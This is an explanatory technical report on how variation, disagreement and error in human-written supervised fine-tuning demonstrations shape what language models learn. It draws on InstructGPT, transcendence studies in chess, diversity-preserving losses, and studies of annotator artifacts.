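# Consistency, variance and error in human-written demonstrations for language models

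## What is a demonstration, and what can go wrong with it?

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is to follow a given text. Developers build such models in stages. In pretraining, which uses by far the most text, they adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next token of web pages, books and computer code as well as it can. For Beam, an open-weight model, this took 23.8 trillion tokens, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions, because in the documents it imitates a question may be followed by an answer, more questions or an advertisement. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of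 a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first step in turning a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers collect prompts, pair each one with a response that shows how the assistant should answer, and train the model further to make those responses more probable. A demonstration is a prompt together with a response that a person wrote for this purpose. This report calls the people who write the responses writers, though the literature also calls them labelers, annotators or contractors. Writers work from guidelines, which are written instructions on what makes a response good. Collecting the demonstrations can take months.

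Ouyang and colleagues made up the sample prompt "Who built the statue of liberty?" to illustrate the kinds of request that users sent. One writer might answer that the French sculptor Frédéric Auguste Bartholdi designed it and Gustave Eiffel engineered the iron frame inside. Another might write a full paragraph covering the French proposal of a gift to the United States, Bartholdi's design, the Paris workshop that hammered the copper sheets, Eiffel's frame, Richard Morris Hunt's pedestal, and the dedication in New York Harbor in October 1886. Both answers are correct. A tourist would want the short one and a pupil with an essay due would want the long one, but a writer can't tell from the prompt who is asking.

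### The SFT loss

Training needs a number to reduce, and in SFT that number, the loss, measures how improbable the model finds the writer's response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives the standard form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta\left(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}\right)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, |*y*| its length in tokens, *y<sub>t</sub>* its *t*-th token, *y<sub><t</sub>* the response tokens before that one, and *p<sub>θ</sub>* the probability under a model with parameters *θ*. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token the writer used. The logarithms add up to log *p*(*y* | *x*), the log-probability of the whole response, so the loss is −log *p*(*y* | *x*) divided by |*y*|. The prompt's tokens serve as context and are not included in the sum.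 If a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the whole response has probability 0.1, the negative logarithm of that is 2.30, and the loss is a third of 2.30, or 0.77.

The target in this formula is whatever token the writer typed, whether or not the answer is true, clear or useful. Training also pushes hardest where the model least expected the writer's token. The model computes each token's probability *p* from a score, and the gradient for the target token's score has size 1 − *p*, so a token that the model thought 2% likely gets nearly ten times the push of one that it thought 90% likely. If the pretrained model already correctly expects "1886" and the writer mistypes it as "1868", training pushes harder on that error than on the rest of the answer, and in the wrong direction.

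A response's length can also affect how much it counts in training. The formula above gives every response the same weight, but some training code averages over all the response tokens in a batch, so the long paragraph about the statue counts several times as much as the single sentence. Either way, the model can lower its loss on both answers only by giving some probability to each, regardless of which is better.

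Ouyang and colleagues' SFT models began to overfit after one epoch (one full pass through the data), meaning that this loss started to rise on demonstrations kept out of training. They trained for 16 epochs anyway, because the extra passes improved both people's ratings of the outputs and the scores from a reward model, a second model that predicts which output people would prefer. The held-out loss measures how closely a model matches the words that particular writers used. Many questions have good answers that no writer happened to give, which is probably part of the reason the loss rose while the ratings and scores improved.

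### InstructGPT's demonstrations

That experiment produced InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, and is still the best-documented early campaign to collect demonstrations. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Researchers checked how often candidates agreed with them when flagging sensitive text and ranking model outputs, and rated the candidates' responses to a few delicate prompts on a scale of 1 to 7. They also asked which topics or cultural groups the candidates felt able to judge. The cutoffs (75% agreement, a score of 6 out of 7) were soft, and the final choice was subjective. None of the criteria directly tested subject knowledge.

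The SFT training set had 12,725 prompts. Contractors wrote 11,295 of them, and the other 1,430 came from customers who had used an early InstructGPT model in OpenAI's web interface. Contractors wrote most of the prompts because customers seldom typed instructions into the original GPT-3, which did not follow them well. The project therefore had to write its own prompts to train a first model that customers would give instructions to.

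The count of 11,295 overstates how much separate writing went into the set. For many prompts, a contractor wrote one instruction, such as labelling the sentiment of a tweet, and several worked examples. From *K* examples the researchers could make *K* training items, each with one example as the target and the other *K* − 1 inside the prompt. This probably also explains why the contractor-written prompts were much longer than the responses to them, with a median of 324 tokens compared with 18.

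Responses averaged 38 tokens on contractor-written prompts. On customer prompts they averaged 88, with a median of 39 and a minimum of zero. These figures cover the 14,378 pairs in the training and validation sets, which together held about 620,000 tokens of response, roughly the length of five novels. Customer prompts account for about a tenth of the pairs but more than a fifth of the response tokens, so averaging by token rather than by response would have given them more weight.

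SFT was the first of InstructGPT's three stages. Contractors then ranked model outputs, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which they used to train the final system. But demonstrations alone made a clear difference, as evaluators preferred the SFT model's outputs to GPT-3's even when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen set of examples in its prompt.

Developers have since moved much of this work to models, though people still write some of it. Apple (2025) reported that it scaled up SFT "by combining human written demonstrations and synthetic data", and that it did the same for its multilingual sets. It also reported having annotators correct a model's tool-using runs step by step until they were fit to train on. Reflection AI generated most of Beam's SFT data with models and filtered it. Handwritten examples appear, mixed with synthetic ones, in the set that teaches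 the model its identity. That set makes up 0.48% of the examples in one of Beam's two SFT mixtures.

### Four things that go by the name of noise

*REALM* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning with data from annotators of uneven skill, describes SFT data as produced by crowdworkers who differ in expertise, familiarity with the task and attention. Calling all of the resulting unevenness "noise" groups together at least four different things, and the statue prompt can illustrate each of them.

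The one-sentence answer and the long paragraph are an example of acceptable variation. Each writer would approve the other's response, and the same person might write the short one on one day and the long one on another. Neither response contains a mistake for a reviewer to correct.

Writers disagree about the ideal when they would not approve of each other's answers. "Built" can mean designed, engineered, physically constructed or paid for. One writer is sure the user wants only a name, so anything beyond Bartholdi is padding. Another thinks an answer without Eiffel is misleading, and a third wants to credit the workshop. Each would mark the others down, even after a discussion, because they hold different standards. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to infer what the user meant and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear, yet annotations of the SFT training prompts still mark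 5.1% as ambiguous. Disagreement does not require an ambiguous prompt. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons between outputs. More careful writers would still disagree in these ways. Somebody has to decide what the guidelines should ask for, and if the people running a project record the minority's answer as a mistake, they have made that decision without noticing.

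A plain error fails a standard that everyone involved accepts, including the person who made it. The writer who typed 1868 would correct it if shown the right date, and a writer who believed that Eiffel was the sculptor would do the same if shown a reference. An empty response is presumably also a plain error, unless the prompt asked for one.

Errors are not always easy to tell apart from disagreements. If a writer answers "the French", a strict reviewer might call this wrong because the pedestal was American work, while a lenient one might accept it as a fair reply to a casual question. Whether the demonstration counts towards the campaign's error rate depends on the reviewer and on how closely the guidelines define an acceptable answer, so an error rate means little without the standard used to judge the answers.

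Drift is a change in the responses over the course of the campaign. In March the guidelines require the shortest correct answer, and writers reply with Bartholdi's name. In June a revision requires helpful context, and the same writers produce the paragraph. Every response follows the guidelines of its month, so a reviewer who reads one batch at a time has no reason to object. The contrast appears only when someone sorts the responses by date. Ouyang and colleagues write that their instructions for InstructGPT evolved over the project as they gave feedback, changed what they recorded about each prompt, better understood what they wanted to measure, and fixed confusing or inconsistent passages. Drift can also happen without new guidelines, as writers get faster, grow bored, leave, or pick up phrases that reviewers seem to like.

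Drift therefore overlaps with the other categories, since the mix of acceptable styles, the standard that writers apply, or the rate of plain errors can change over time. A single response can also have several problems at once. For example, the June paragraph about the statue may also have the wrong date.

### Random and systematic error

Plain errors can also be either random or systematic, which determines whether more data will help. Random errors vary from writer to writer. For example, one types 1868, another types 1896, and a third misspells Bartholdi. A systematic error is the same mistake in many responses, perhaps because a popular reference page or the model answer in the guidelines credits Eiffel with the design.

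If five writers answer the same question and each independently gets the date wrong one time in five, the chance that three or more of them are wrong is just under 6%. With 25 writers, the chance of a wrong majority falls below one in a thousand. But if all the writers copy dates from one page, and that page is wrong for one question in five, the majority is wrong one time in five, however many writers there are. The individual error rate is 20% in both cases, so an audit that reports only that rate would not distinguish them.

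According to *REALM*, most pipelines combine annotators' answers by majority vote before training and discard the record of who gave which answer. Voting works for short labels with random errors, but it is harder to apply to written responses because no two writers produce the same paragraph. Demonstration datasets also often have only one response per prompt, as InstructGPT's did, which leaves nothing to vote on. An error can then be outweighed only inside the model, by demonstrations for related prompts and by what the model learned in pretraining. Many correct mentions of 1886 in the pretraining text contradict a wrong date for the statue, but there may be nothing to contradict an error about an obscure company's refund policy.

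An error that one writer makes every time is a middle case. It looks random across the whole workforce, since nobody else shares it, but it is regular within that writer's output. If InstructGPT's contractors had split the training prompts evenly, each would have covered over 300, enough to repeat a private misconception many times. A project that discards the writers' identities loses the easiest way of finding such an error. The way the researchers assembled items from worked examples can also multiply a mistake. If one of five examples under an instruction has a wrong label, that label is the training target in one item and appears in the prompts of the other four as a pattern to follow.

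The people who run a campaign can also introduce systematic deviations. The instructions for labelling InstructGPT's training data ranked helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues reversed the order because they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. They explain that any other ranking in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for future work. Contractors who followed the training instructions made no mistake, but by the standard of the final evaluations, their data consistently favoured helpfulness too much. Comparing one contractor's work with another's would not have revealed this, since they all had the same instructions.

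## What does a model learn when several different answers are acceptable?

Suppose that 70 of every 100 writers answer the question about the Statue of Liberty with the one-sentence reply and the other 30 with the paragraph, and that each reply is always the same text. The model gives the sentence a probability *q* and the paragraph 1 − *q*. If the loss on a response is the negative logarithm of its probability, the average loss is −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*). This is lowest at *q* = 0.7, where it is 0.61, compared with 0.69 at *q* = 0.5 and 1.39 at *q* = 0.99. SFT therefore trains the model to give the two replies in the same proportions as the writers did, rather than to choose the better one or compromise between them.

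### The mixture of writers

The same holds for any number of writers and replies. Say that writer *k* contributed a share *w<sub>k</sub>* of the demonstrations and would answer prompt *x* with response *y* with probability *p<sub>k</sub>*(*y* | *x*). A response drawn from the whole pool then has the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(y \mid x)$$

and this weighted average is the mixture of the writers. The average loss of a model *p<sub>θ</sub>* on responses from the pool splits into two terms:

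$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x) + \sum_y p(y \mid x)\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

The term without *θ* is the entropy of the writers' responses, a measure of how varied they are, and training cannot change it. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the writers' distribution and the model's. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the loss is lowest when the model matches the writers' mixture. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) derive this in *Transcendence* for writers with equal shares. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, applies the same formula to writing style, with one component for each author in the training data.

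If one writer supplies 10% of the demonstrations and gets 40% of them wrong, those errors make up 4% of the pool, and a model that fits the pool perfectly will make them 4% of the time. If three writers contribute equally and are right 95%, 90% and 50% of the time, such a model will be right 78% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove in general that when all writers cover the same prompts equally, and the model samples from its learned probabilities unchanged, its average score is the average of the writers' scores, so it cannot beat the best writer.

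This idealised result assumes unlimited demonstrations and a model flexible enough to fit any distribution. The standard formula also divides each response's loss by its length, which tilts the mixture towards short answers. When this loss is minimised, a response's probability is proportional to its share of the data divided by its length. If writers give a 10-token answer and a 100-token answer equally often, the model gives the short one 91% of the time. Code that averages the loss over all the tokens in a large batch very nearly reproduces the writers' mixture, because the long answer's extra weight goes to its extra tokens and doesn't affect the choice between the two answers.

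### Covering every answer or settling on one

The SFT loss grows without limit as the model's probability for an answer that writers give approaches zero. Researchers therefore call the objective mode-covering, where a mode is a peak in a distribution. Exchanging *p* and *p<sub>θ</sub>* in the KL divergence gives the reverse KL divergence, which is mode-seeking. It averages over the model's own outputs, so it penalizes the model for producing answers that writers rarely give, but not directly for leaving out answers they often give.

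The difference is easiest to see in a model too rigid to fit the data. Suppose that writers give the sentence 49% of the time, the paragraph 49%, and a muddled cross between them 2%, and that the model can either put 98% on the sentence and 1% on each of the others, or put a third on each. The ordinary KL divergence is 1.58 for the peaked setting and 0.32 for the even one, so SFT would lead to the even setting, and the model would give the muddled answer a third of the time. The reverse KL divergence is 0.63 for the peaked setting and 0.68 for the even one, so a mode-seeking objective would lead to the peaked setting, and the model would almost never give the paragraph, although about half the writers give it.

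A large language model can spread its probability over several different answers. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that because tokens are discrete, the forward and reverse KL divergences are both fairly easy to optimise and lead to the same solution, as long as developers can estimate them properly. The reverse divergence is hard to estimate because it requires the probability that the writers would have given to whatever the model generates, and a finite set of demonstrations does not supply that. Training on a reward is more strongly mode-seeking. Unless developers add a term that discourages it, the model earns the highest average reward by always giving the highest-scoring answer, whatever the writers did.

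### Inferring the writer from the text so far

A response has many tokens, and the mixture applies to the response as a whole. It doesn't follow that the model picks a new writer at every word. The probability of the next token under the mixture is

$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \sum_k P(k \mid x, y_{<t})\; p_k(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad P(k \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto w_k\, p_k(y_{<t} \mid x)$$

where *P*(*k* | *x*, *y*<sub><*t*</sub>) is the probability that writer *k* is the source, given the text so far. Each writer starts with a weight equal to their share of the data, and every token multiplies that weight by how likely the writer was to use it. This is Bayes' rule.

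Suppose a careless writer supplies 10% of the demonstrations and begins half of them with "Great question!", while the other writers begin that way 5% of the time. Among 1,000 responses, 50 of the careless writer's 100 have the opening, as do 45 of the others' 900. The careless writer therefore wrote 53% of the responses with the opening. If the careless writer makes a mistake in 40% of responses and the others in 5%, the error rate is 8.5% overall, but 23% after "Great question!" and 7% after any other opening. If a second habit is also ten times as common in the careless writer's responses, and occurs independently of the opening within each group of writers, the careless writer wrote 92% of the responses with both habits.

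A model can learn which habits occur together in a writer's responses without any record of who wrote what, because the pattern is already in the distribution of whole responses. If a small tail of bad demonstrations came from one careless writer, a response from such a model that happened to start in that writer's manner would tend to continue with that writer's mistakes. How strongly real models do this depends on how distinct and detectable writers' habits are.

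Related ideas apply to the much larger population of authors in pretraining text. *PICLe* (2024) treats a model's output as an average over personas, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt. To steer the model towards a chosen persona, it adds well-chosen examples to the prompt, which raise that persona's weight. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that a model infers from the context whether the text comes from a truthful or an untruthful group of authors and continues accordingly. This requires truthful authors to share some feature, and the paper leaves open whether that feature is truth or a superficial mark of truthful text. The careless writer's opening is a superficial mark of this kind.

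### Robots that average

Averaging several acceptable answers can produce a bad one, a problem that affects robot imitation but mostly not language models. In robot imitation, human operators steer a robot arm by remote control, and a program called a policy learns from the recordings which movement to make in each situation. Movements are continuous quantities, so they can be averaged. If half the operators go around an obstacle to the left and half to the right, a policy that outputs a single movement and minimises the squared error will output the mean of the two, which leads straight into the obstacle. A language model assigns a separate probability to each token, so it can give "designed" and "engineered" 50% each without having to blend them.

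Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, collected demonstrations from six operators of mixed skill: two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. Each gave 50 demonstrations per task. The researchers compared a plain imitation policy, which sees only the current situation, with one that has a memory of earlier steps. On a task that involves picking up a square nut and placing it on a rod, the success rates were:

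| Demonstrations | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from the inexperienced pair | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 from the experienced pair | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| All 200 together | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Adding the less skilled operators' demonstrations hurt the policy without memory but helped the one with it. The same happened on an easier task, moving a drink can between bins, where success fell from 83.3% to 76.0% without memory and rose slightly from 99.3% to 100% with it. This may be because the arm's recent movements give evidence about whose style the policy is following, much as the opening words of a response do. Mandlekar and colleagues give a more general reason, that people don't base their actions only on what they currently see.

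The experiment can't isolate the averaging problem because combining the two pairs changes the skill of the demonstrators, the variety of their strategies and the amount of data all at once. The figures are the best success rates seen during training, averaged over three runs. Mandlekar and colleagues also compared the full set of 300 demonstrations with 200 from a single experienced operator. The larger set did worse on the nut task (52.7% against 78.7% without memory), which they thought was probably because it contained both poor and differing solutions.

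### Temperature as a vote

Developers usually adjust a model's learned probabilities before sampling from them. At sampling temperature *T*, each probability *p* becomes *p*<sup>1/*T*</sup>, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a question has one correct answer, with probability 0.6, and four different wrong ones with probability 0.1 each. At temperature 1 the model is right 60% of the time. At 0.5 the probabilities are squared, giving 0.36 for the correct answer and 0.01 for each wrong one, so the model is right 0.36/0.40 = 90% of the time.

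If the writers share a mistake, the same setting lowers accuracy. When a wrong answer has probability 0.6 and the correct one 0.4, squaring gives 0.36 and 0.16, so after normalizing the model is right only 31% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, a limit called greedy decoding, the model always gives the most common answer, so accuracy goes to 100% when errors are scattered and 0% when they are shared. Low temperature therefore acts like a vote among the writers, which filters out random errors but reinforces systematic ones.

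Lowering the temperature also favors the majority answer when the choice is a matter of taste. If the model gives the sentence a probability of 70% and the paragraph 30%, sampling at temperature 0.5 produces the sentence 84% of the time and greedy decoding always produces it, though both replies were good.

These figures are exact only if a single token decides the answer, because models apply temperature one token at a time. In longer responses, greedy decoding can produce a wrong answer even when most writers gave the correct one. For example, 60% of writers might give the correct answer, split equally among three phrasings that start with different tokens, while 25% give a wrong answer that always starts with the same token. Greedy decoding then gives the wrong answer, because its first token has probability 0.25 and each correct first token has only 0.2.

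### Chess players and simulated experts

Zhang and colleagues use "transcendence" to mean that a model scores higher than every expert who produced its training data. They prove that, in their setting, sampling at a low enough temperature achieves transcendence if and only if always choosing the model's most probable answer would beat the best expert. This can happen with a single expert who makes mistakes at random, or with several who are each good in a different area and guess elsewhere.

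They tested the idea on chess, drawing on about a billion games from 2023 on the website lichess.org, whose players served as the experts. They trained language models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in written records of the games. One model was trained only on players rated up to 1,000, another on players up to 1,300 and a third on players up to 1,500. A rating estimates a player's strength from results, and a player rated 500 points higher than an opponent should take about 95% of the points. The models were not given the board or the rules. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

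At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to players rated 1,000 and 1,300 played at around 1,500. The gain over temperature 1 came mostly from a few positions in each game. By Stockfish's evaluation, the weakest model's average chance of winning was 37.8% with moves sampled at temperature 1 and 40.0% at 0.001. The model chose Stockfish's top move 22.6% of the time at temperature 1 and 29.6% at 0.001. The gain in winning chance, about two percentage points per position, is small but can add up over the roughly 38 moves the model makes in a game. This fits the idea that weak players make different blunders, so the move most of them choose is often sound.

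The third model, which learned from players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 may be a noisy version of one rated 1,500, but that a player rated 1,500 isn't a noisy version of one rated 2,000. In support, they show that players in the higher-rated datasets choose more similar moves in common positions. With only three datasets, this evidence is suggestive at best. A network of that size might be unable to play much above 1,500 without seeing the board, which would produce the same pattern.

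In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled the errors more closely by simulating the experts. The experts wrote sentences about invented people and places, so that pretraining could not help, and these sentences were used to fine-tune the small language model GPT-2. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and held randomly chosen wrong beliefs about the rest. With 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding, but at temperature 1 it stayed near the experts' own level. Greedy decoding can still pick the correct answer when only a fifth of the experts know it, because that answer only has to be more common than each of the many wrong alternatives.

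Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which voting does not correct. A model can still do better than its sources if the people who know a subject are the ones who write about it, because each writer's share in the mixture then depends on the prompt. For example, one writer might be right 90% of the time on history and 50% on law, and another the reverse, so that each is right 70% of the time overall. If each writes nine-tenths of the demonstrations in their stronger subject, the model is right 86% of the time at temperature 1, without voting. For two writers, Abreu and colleagues show that such a gain requires each writer's share to be larger, on average, where that writer does better. Their experiments with simulated specialists also gave high accuracy when there were enough experts and these mostly kept to what they knew, even though each knew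 at most a tenth of the facts.

### The tail and the cap

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models of that name, argues that even proficient annotators vary a lot in how they write, and that an SFT model learns this variation, including the tail of poorly executed responses. It also argues that the writing ability of the most skilled annotators caps the model's performance. The paper gives both as reasons to use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on people's comparisons that followed SFT in InstructGPT.

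The claim about the tail follows from the mixture result, at least at temperature 1. Low temperature removes much of the tail when the bad responses differ from one another, but none of it when they share a mistake. *Llama 2* supports the argument for RLHF with a plot of answer scores for successive versions of the model, where the worst answers become rarer as training moves from SFT to RLHF.

The researchers asserted the cap without testing it, and it is wrong as a general rule. It can be too high, since Zhang and colleagues prove that with equal shares and temperature 1 the model matches only the average of its writers, which is well below the best of them if their skill varies. But models can also exceed the cap. Two of the chess models beat the strongest players in their data with no reward signal, and the model in the two-specialists example exceeds the cap even without a lower temperature.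 Researchers have also reported that models can outperform a weaker model whose answers they learned from.

The cap still holds in a narrower form, because voting and routing can only recombine what some writer already does. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors in this way doesn't show that a model can find solutions no expert would. *Llama 2* suggests that RLHF can go further, since a model may produce a better answer than any annotator could write, and annotators can still recognise it as better. None of these studies measured whether SFT alone can exceed the best writer at long, open-ended responses. Chess moves and single facts are much easier to vote on, because everyone who has the right answer gives it in the same form.

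### Losses that preserve several answers

In theory, SFT keeps every acceptable answer in its right proportion, but in practice it narrows the output. A campaign usually collects only one response to each prompt, and the loss on that prompt alone is lowest when the model gives that response probability 1. Li and colleagues describe how this happens token by token. Suppose four candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the writer used the third. The gradient raises that token's score by 0.8 and lowers the others by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. If the writer typed "I like coffee", the score for "tea" falls too, even if "tea" would have been just as sensible, and the process has no natural stopping point.

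Their alternative, GEM, computes these pushes from a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, raised to the power 1/*β* and rescaled, with *β* set to 0.7 in most experiments. If the writer's token has 90% and one alternative has the other 10%, the standard loss pushes with a strength of 0.10 and GEM with 0.04, so the training signal weakens earlier. Li and colleagues prove that the ideal result of GEM is the writers' distribution raised to the power *β*, which is flatter than the mixture. In the earlier example, with one correct answer at 0.6 and four wrong ones at 0.1, an ideal GEM model would be right 47% of the time at temperature 1. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 would restore the 60% exactly.

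Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, prove that GEM is equivalent to the ordinary loss computed on temperature-scaled probabilities. If training reached the common optimum, GEM would therefore add nothing that a temperature setting couldn't. They note that real fine-tuning stops well short of that point, which is why the two methods give different models. They also add focal loss, a weighting that reduces the influence of tokens the model already predicts well and so gives rarer patterns relatively more influence. They call the combination TOFU.

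Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, and measured how much the answers to the same prompt overlap in wording. For a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on short instructions, the results were:

| Training | Overlap (lower is more varied) | Quality, 0–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Standard SFT loss | 44.5 | 4.2 |
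| GEM | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR, an earlier diversity loss | 2.9 | 2.0 |

The standard loss increased the overlap in all but one of the twelve combinations of model and test. The size of the effect is less certain. When Li and colleagues compared a Llama model before and after standard SFT on general questions, the overlap rose only from 26.4 to 28.9, perhaps because they had put five examples in the pretrained model's prompt, which makes its answers less varied. The λ-PR row shows that variety alone is a poor target, because a model can always increase it by writing worse.

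These methods help little when a user reads only one answer. In Li and colleagues' tests, a single answer from the GEM model beat GPT-4's 24.9% of the time, compared with 24.5% for the standard loss. GEM helped more when the model wrote 32 answers and a reward model picked the best, which won 50.4% of the time compared with 47.3%. In programming tasks, GEM raised the chance that at least one of 100 attempts worked from 75.5% to 82.5%. Scores on six general benchmarks also fell less with GEM, by an average of 0.3 points compared with 1.5.

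In mathematics, the extra variety can make individual attempts less accurate. With TOFU, one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved more of the school problems in the GSM8K test at least once (88.0% against 81.7%), but the share of its attempts that were correct fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. Klypa and Cherednichenko describe average success as stagnant or slightly lower, which understates the drop in this case. Such a model is useful if its attempts are checked, but otherwise worse.

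The open problem for human-written demonstrations is that all of these losses treat a rare good answer and a rare mistake alike. Flattening the mixture preserves the paragraph about the statue, but it also preserves the careless writer's mistakes. Focal weighting shifts some emphasis from the least expected tokens to moderately unexpected ones, which may limit the influence of typing errors. The experiments don't settle this because models wrote the responses in both Alpaca and UltraFeedback, the set Li and colleagues used, so neither study varied the skill of human writers.

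A single temperature or a single *β* also treats "Who built the Statue of Liberty?" and "Write a poem" alike, although people want one answer to the first and many possible answers to the second. *Llama 2* found that RLHF partly separated the two cases. It sampled 25 responses from successive versions of the model to each of ten creative and ten factual prompts, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. On creative prompts, a higher temperature kept producing more varied answers, much as it did for the SFT model. On factual prompts, later versions increasingly gave the same response whatever the temperature. The test measured overlap in wording, so a model that repeated the same wrong answer would have scored just as well.

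## How much do writers differ, and does the model pick up their habits?

A careless writer's mistakes can stay tied to that writer's phrasing only if the phrasing identifies the writer and the model can detect this. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested both conditions in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, before chat assistants were common. They looked for what this report calls writer artifacts, which are habits of one writer or group that a model can learn but that have nothing to do with the task.

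### Three datasets with known writers

The tests needed datasets that recorded who wrote each example. Geva and colleagues used three, all with text written by crowd workers, to test BERT-base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters. For MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, and the model had to classify the pair. The other two datasets have multiple-choice questions for the model to answer. In OpenBookQA, each question is about a given scientific fact, and in CommonsenseQA, each links two everyday concepts.

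In one experiment, the researchers put the writer's identifier in front of every example and retrained the model. In another, they trained on examples from everyone except five writers who had each contributed little, tested on those five writers' examples, and compared the result with that from a random split of the same size. They did this with five such groups per dataset.

| | MNLI | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
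|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 402,517 | 5,457 | 11,096 |
| Writers | 380 | 84 | 132 |
| Share from the five most productive writers | 22% | 53% | 70% |
| Accuracy without the writer's identity | 82.9% | 52.2% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy with it | 84.5% | 56.4% | 55.3% |
| Change on unseen writers, in points (mean of five groups) | −0.8 | −16.7 | −1.1 |

Giving the model an identifier for the writer raised accuracy on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12). An identifier helps when a writer's habits correlate with the right answer. For example, a writer of multiple-choice questions might tend to make the correct option the longest.

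A model can also recognise writers from their text alone. The researchers trained BERT to identify each text's writer, choosing among the five most productive writers and "other". They scored it with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. F1 was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top writers of CommonsenseQA and 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for the top writers of MNLI.

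Only OpenBookQA showed a clear loss on unseen writers, with accuracy falling by 12 to 23 points for all five groups. The test sets had about 44 to 131 questions each, so the individual figures are rough, but it's unlikely that all five would fall this far by chance. On CommonsenseQA, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 9.5 points to a gain of 6.5 across the groups, and repeated runs varied by about as much.

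To check whether unseen writers had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues held out one productive writer at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that writer's examples into the training set while keeping its size fixed. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but barely changed on MNLI. Difficulty alone would not explain the large gains, but some of the improvement could come from content rather than style, since a productive writer may also return to the same subjects and reuse the same answer options.

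### Writers' shortcuts

Some habits come from saving effort. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, collected 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from 73 writers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They logged time and keystrokes and looked for signs of shortcuts, such as spending little time, typing the correct option first, taking the answer from the first or last sentence of the passage, repeating wording across questions, and copying from the passage. These signs correlated moderately with the writers' scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Passage length and the number of questions a writer had already written did not predict the signs, so taking shortcuts seems to depend more on the person than on the task.

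A model that never saw the passage answered 42% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Questions by the most shortcut-prone writers were easier for models that used such shortcuts, and they made worse training data. Across seven ways of ranking the writers, models trained on the most shortcut-prone third averaged 85.1% on the remaining questions, compared with 87.5% for models trained on randomly chosen writers. Signs of shortcut-taking predicted much less for single questions than when averaged over a writer's whole output, so a campaign has a practical reason to record who wrote each question.

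Malaviya and colleagues also say that they replicated the earlier finding that models generalise poorly to unseen writers, but their figures don't support this. Models trained on questions from randomly chosen writers and tested on questions from other writers averaged 87.5%, the same as models trained on a random sample of questions regardless of who wrote them. One possible reason is that the researchers asked each person to write at most 32 questions, less than 3% of the total, so no single writer dominated the dataset.

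### The effective number of writers

A headcount can hide how few people produced most of the data. If writer *k* supplied a share *w<sub>k</sub>* of the demonstrations, the effective number of writers is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

The sum is the probability that two demonstrations drawn at random (with replacement) have the same writer. If 40 writers each wrote the same number of demonstrations, the sum is 1/40, so the effective number of writers is 40.

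Suppose instead that 5 of the 40 writers supply 80% of the data and the other 35 supply the rest, with equal shares within each group. Each of the five has a share of 0.16, and their squares add up to 0.128. The others each have about 0.0057, and their squares add up to about 0.001. The effective number is 1/0.129, or about 7.7. Hiring more occasional writers would hardly help, because the five alone limit the effective number to 1/0.128, or about 7.8. Capping every writer at 5% of the data, with the 35 still sharing the rest equally, would raise it to 35.

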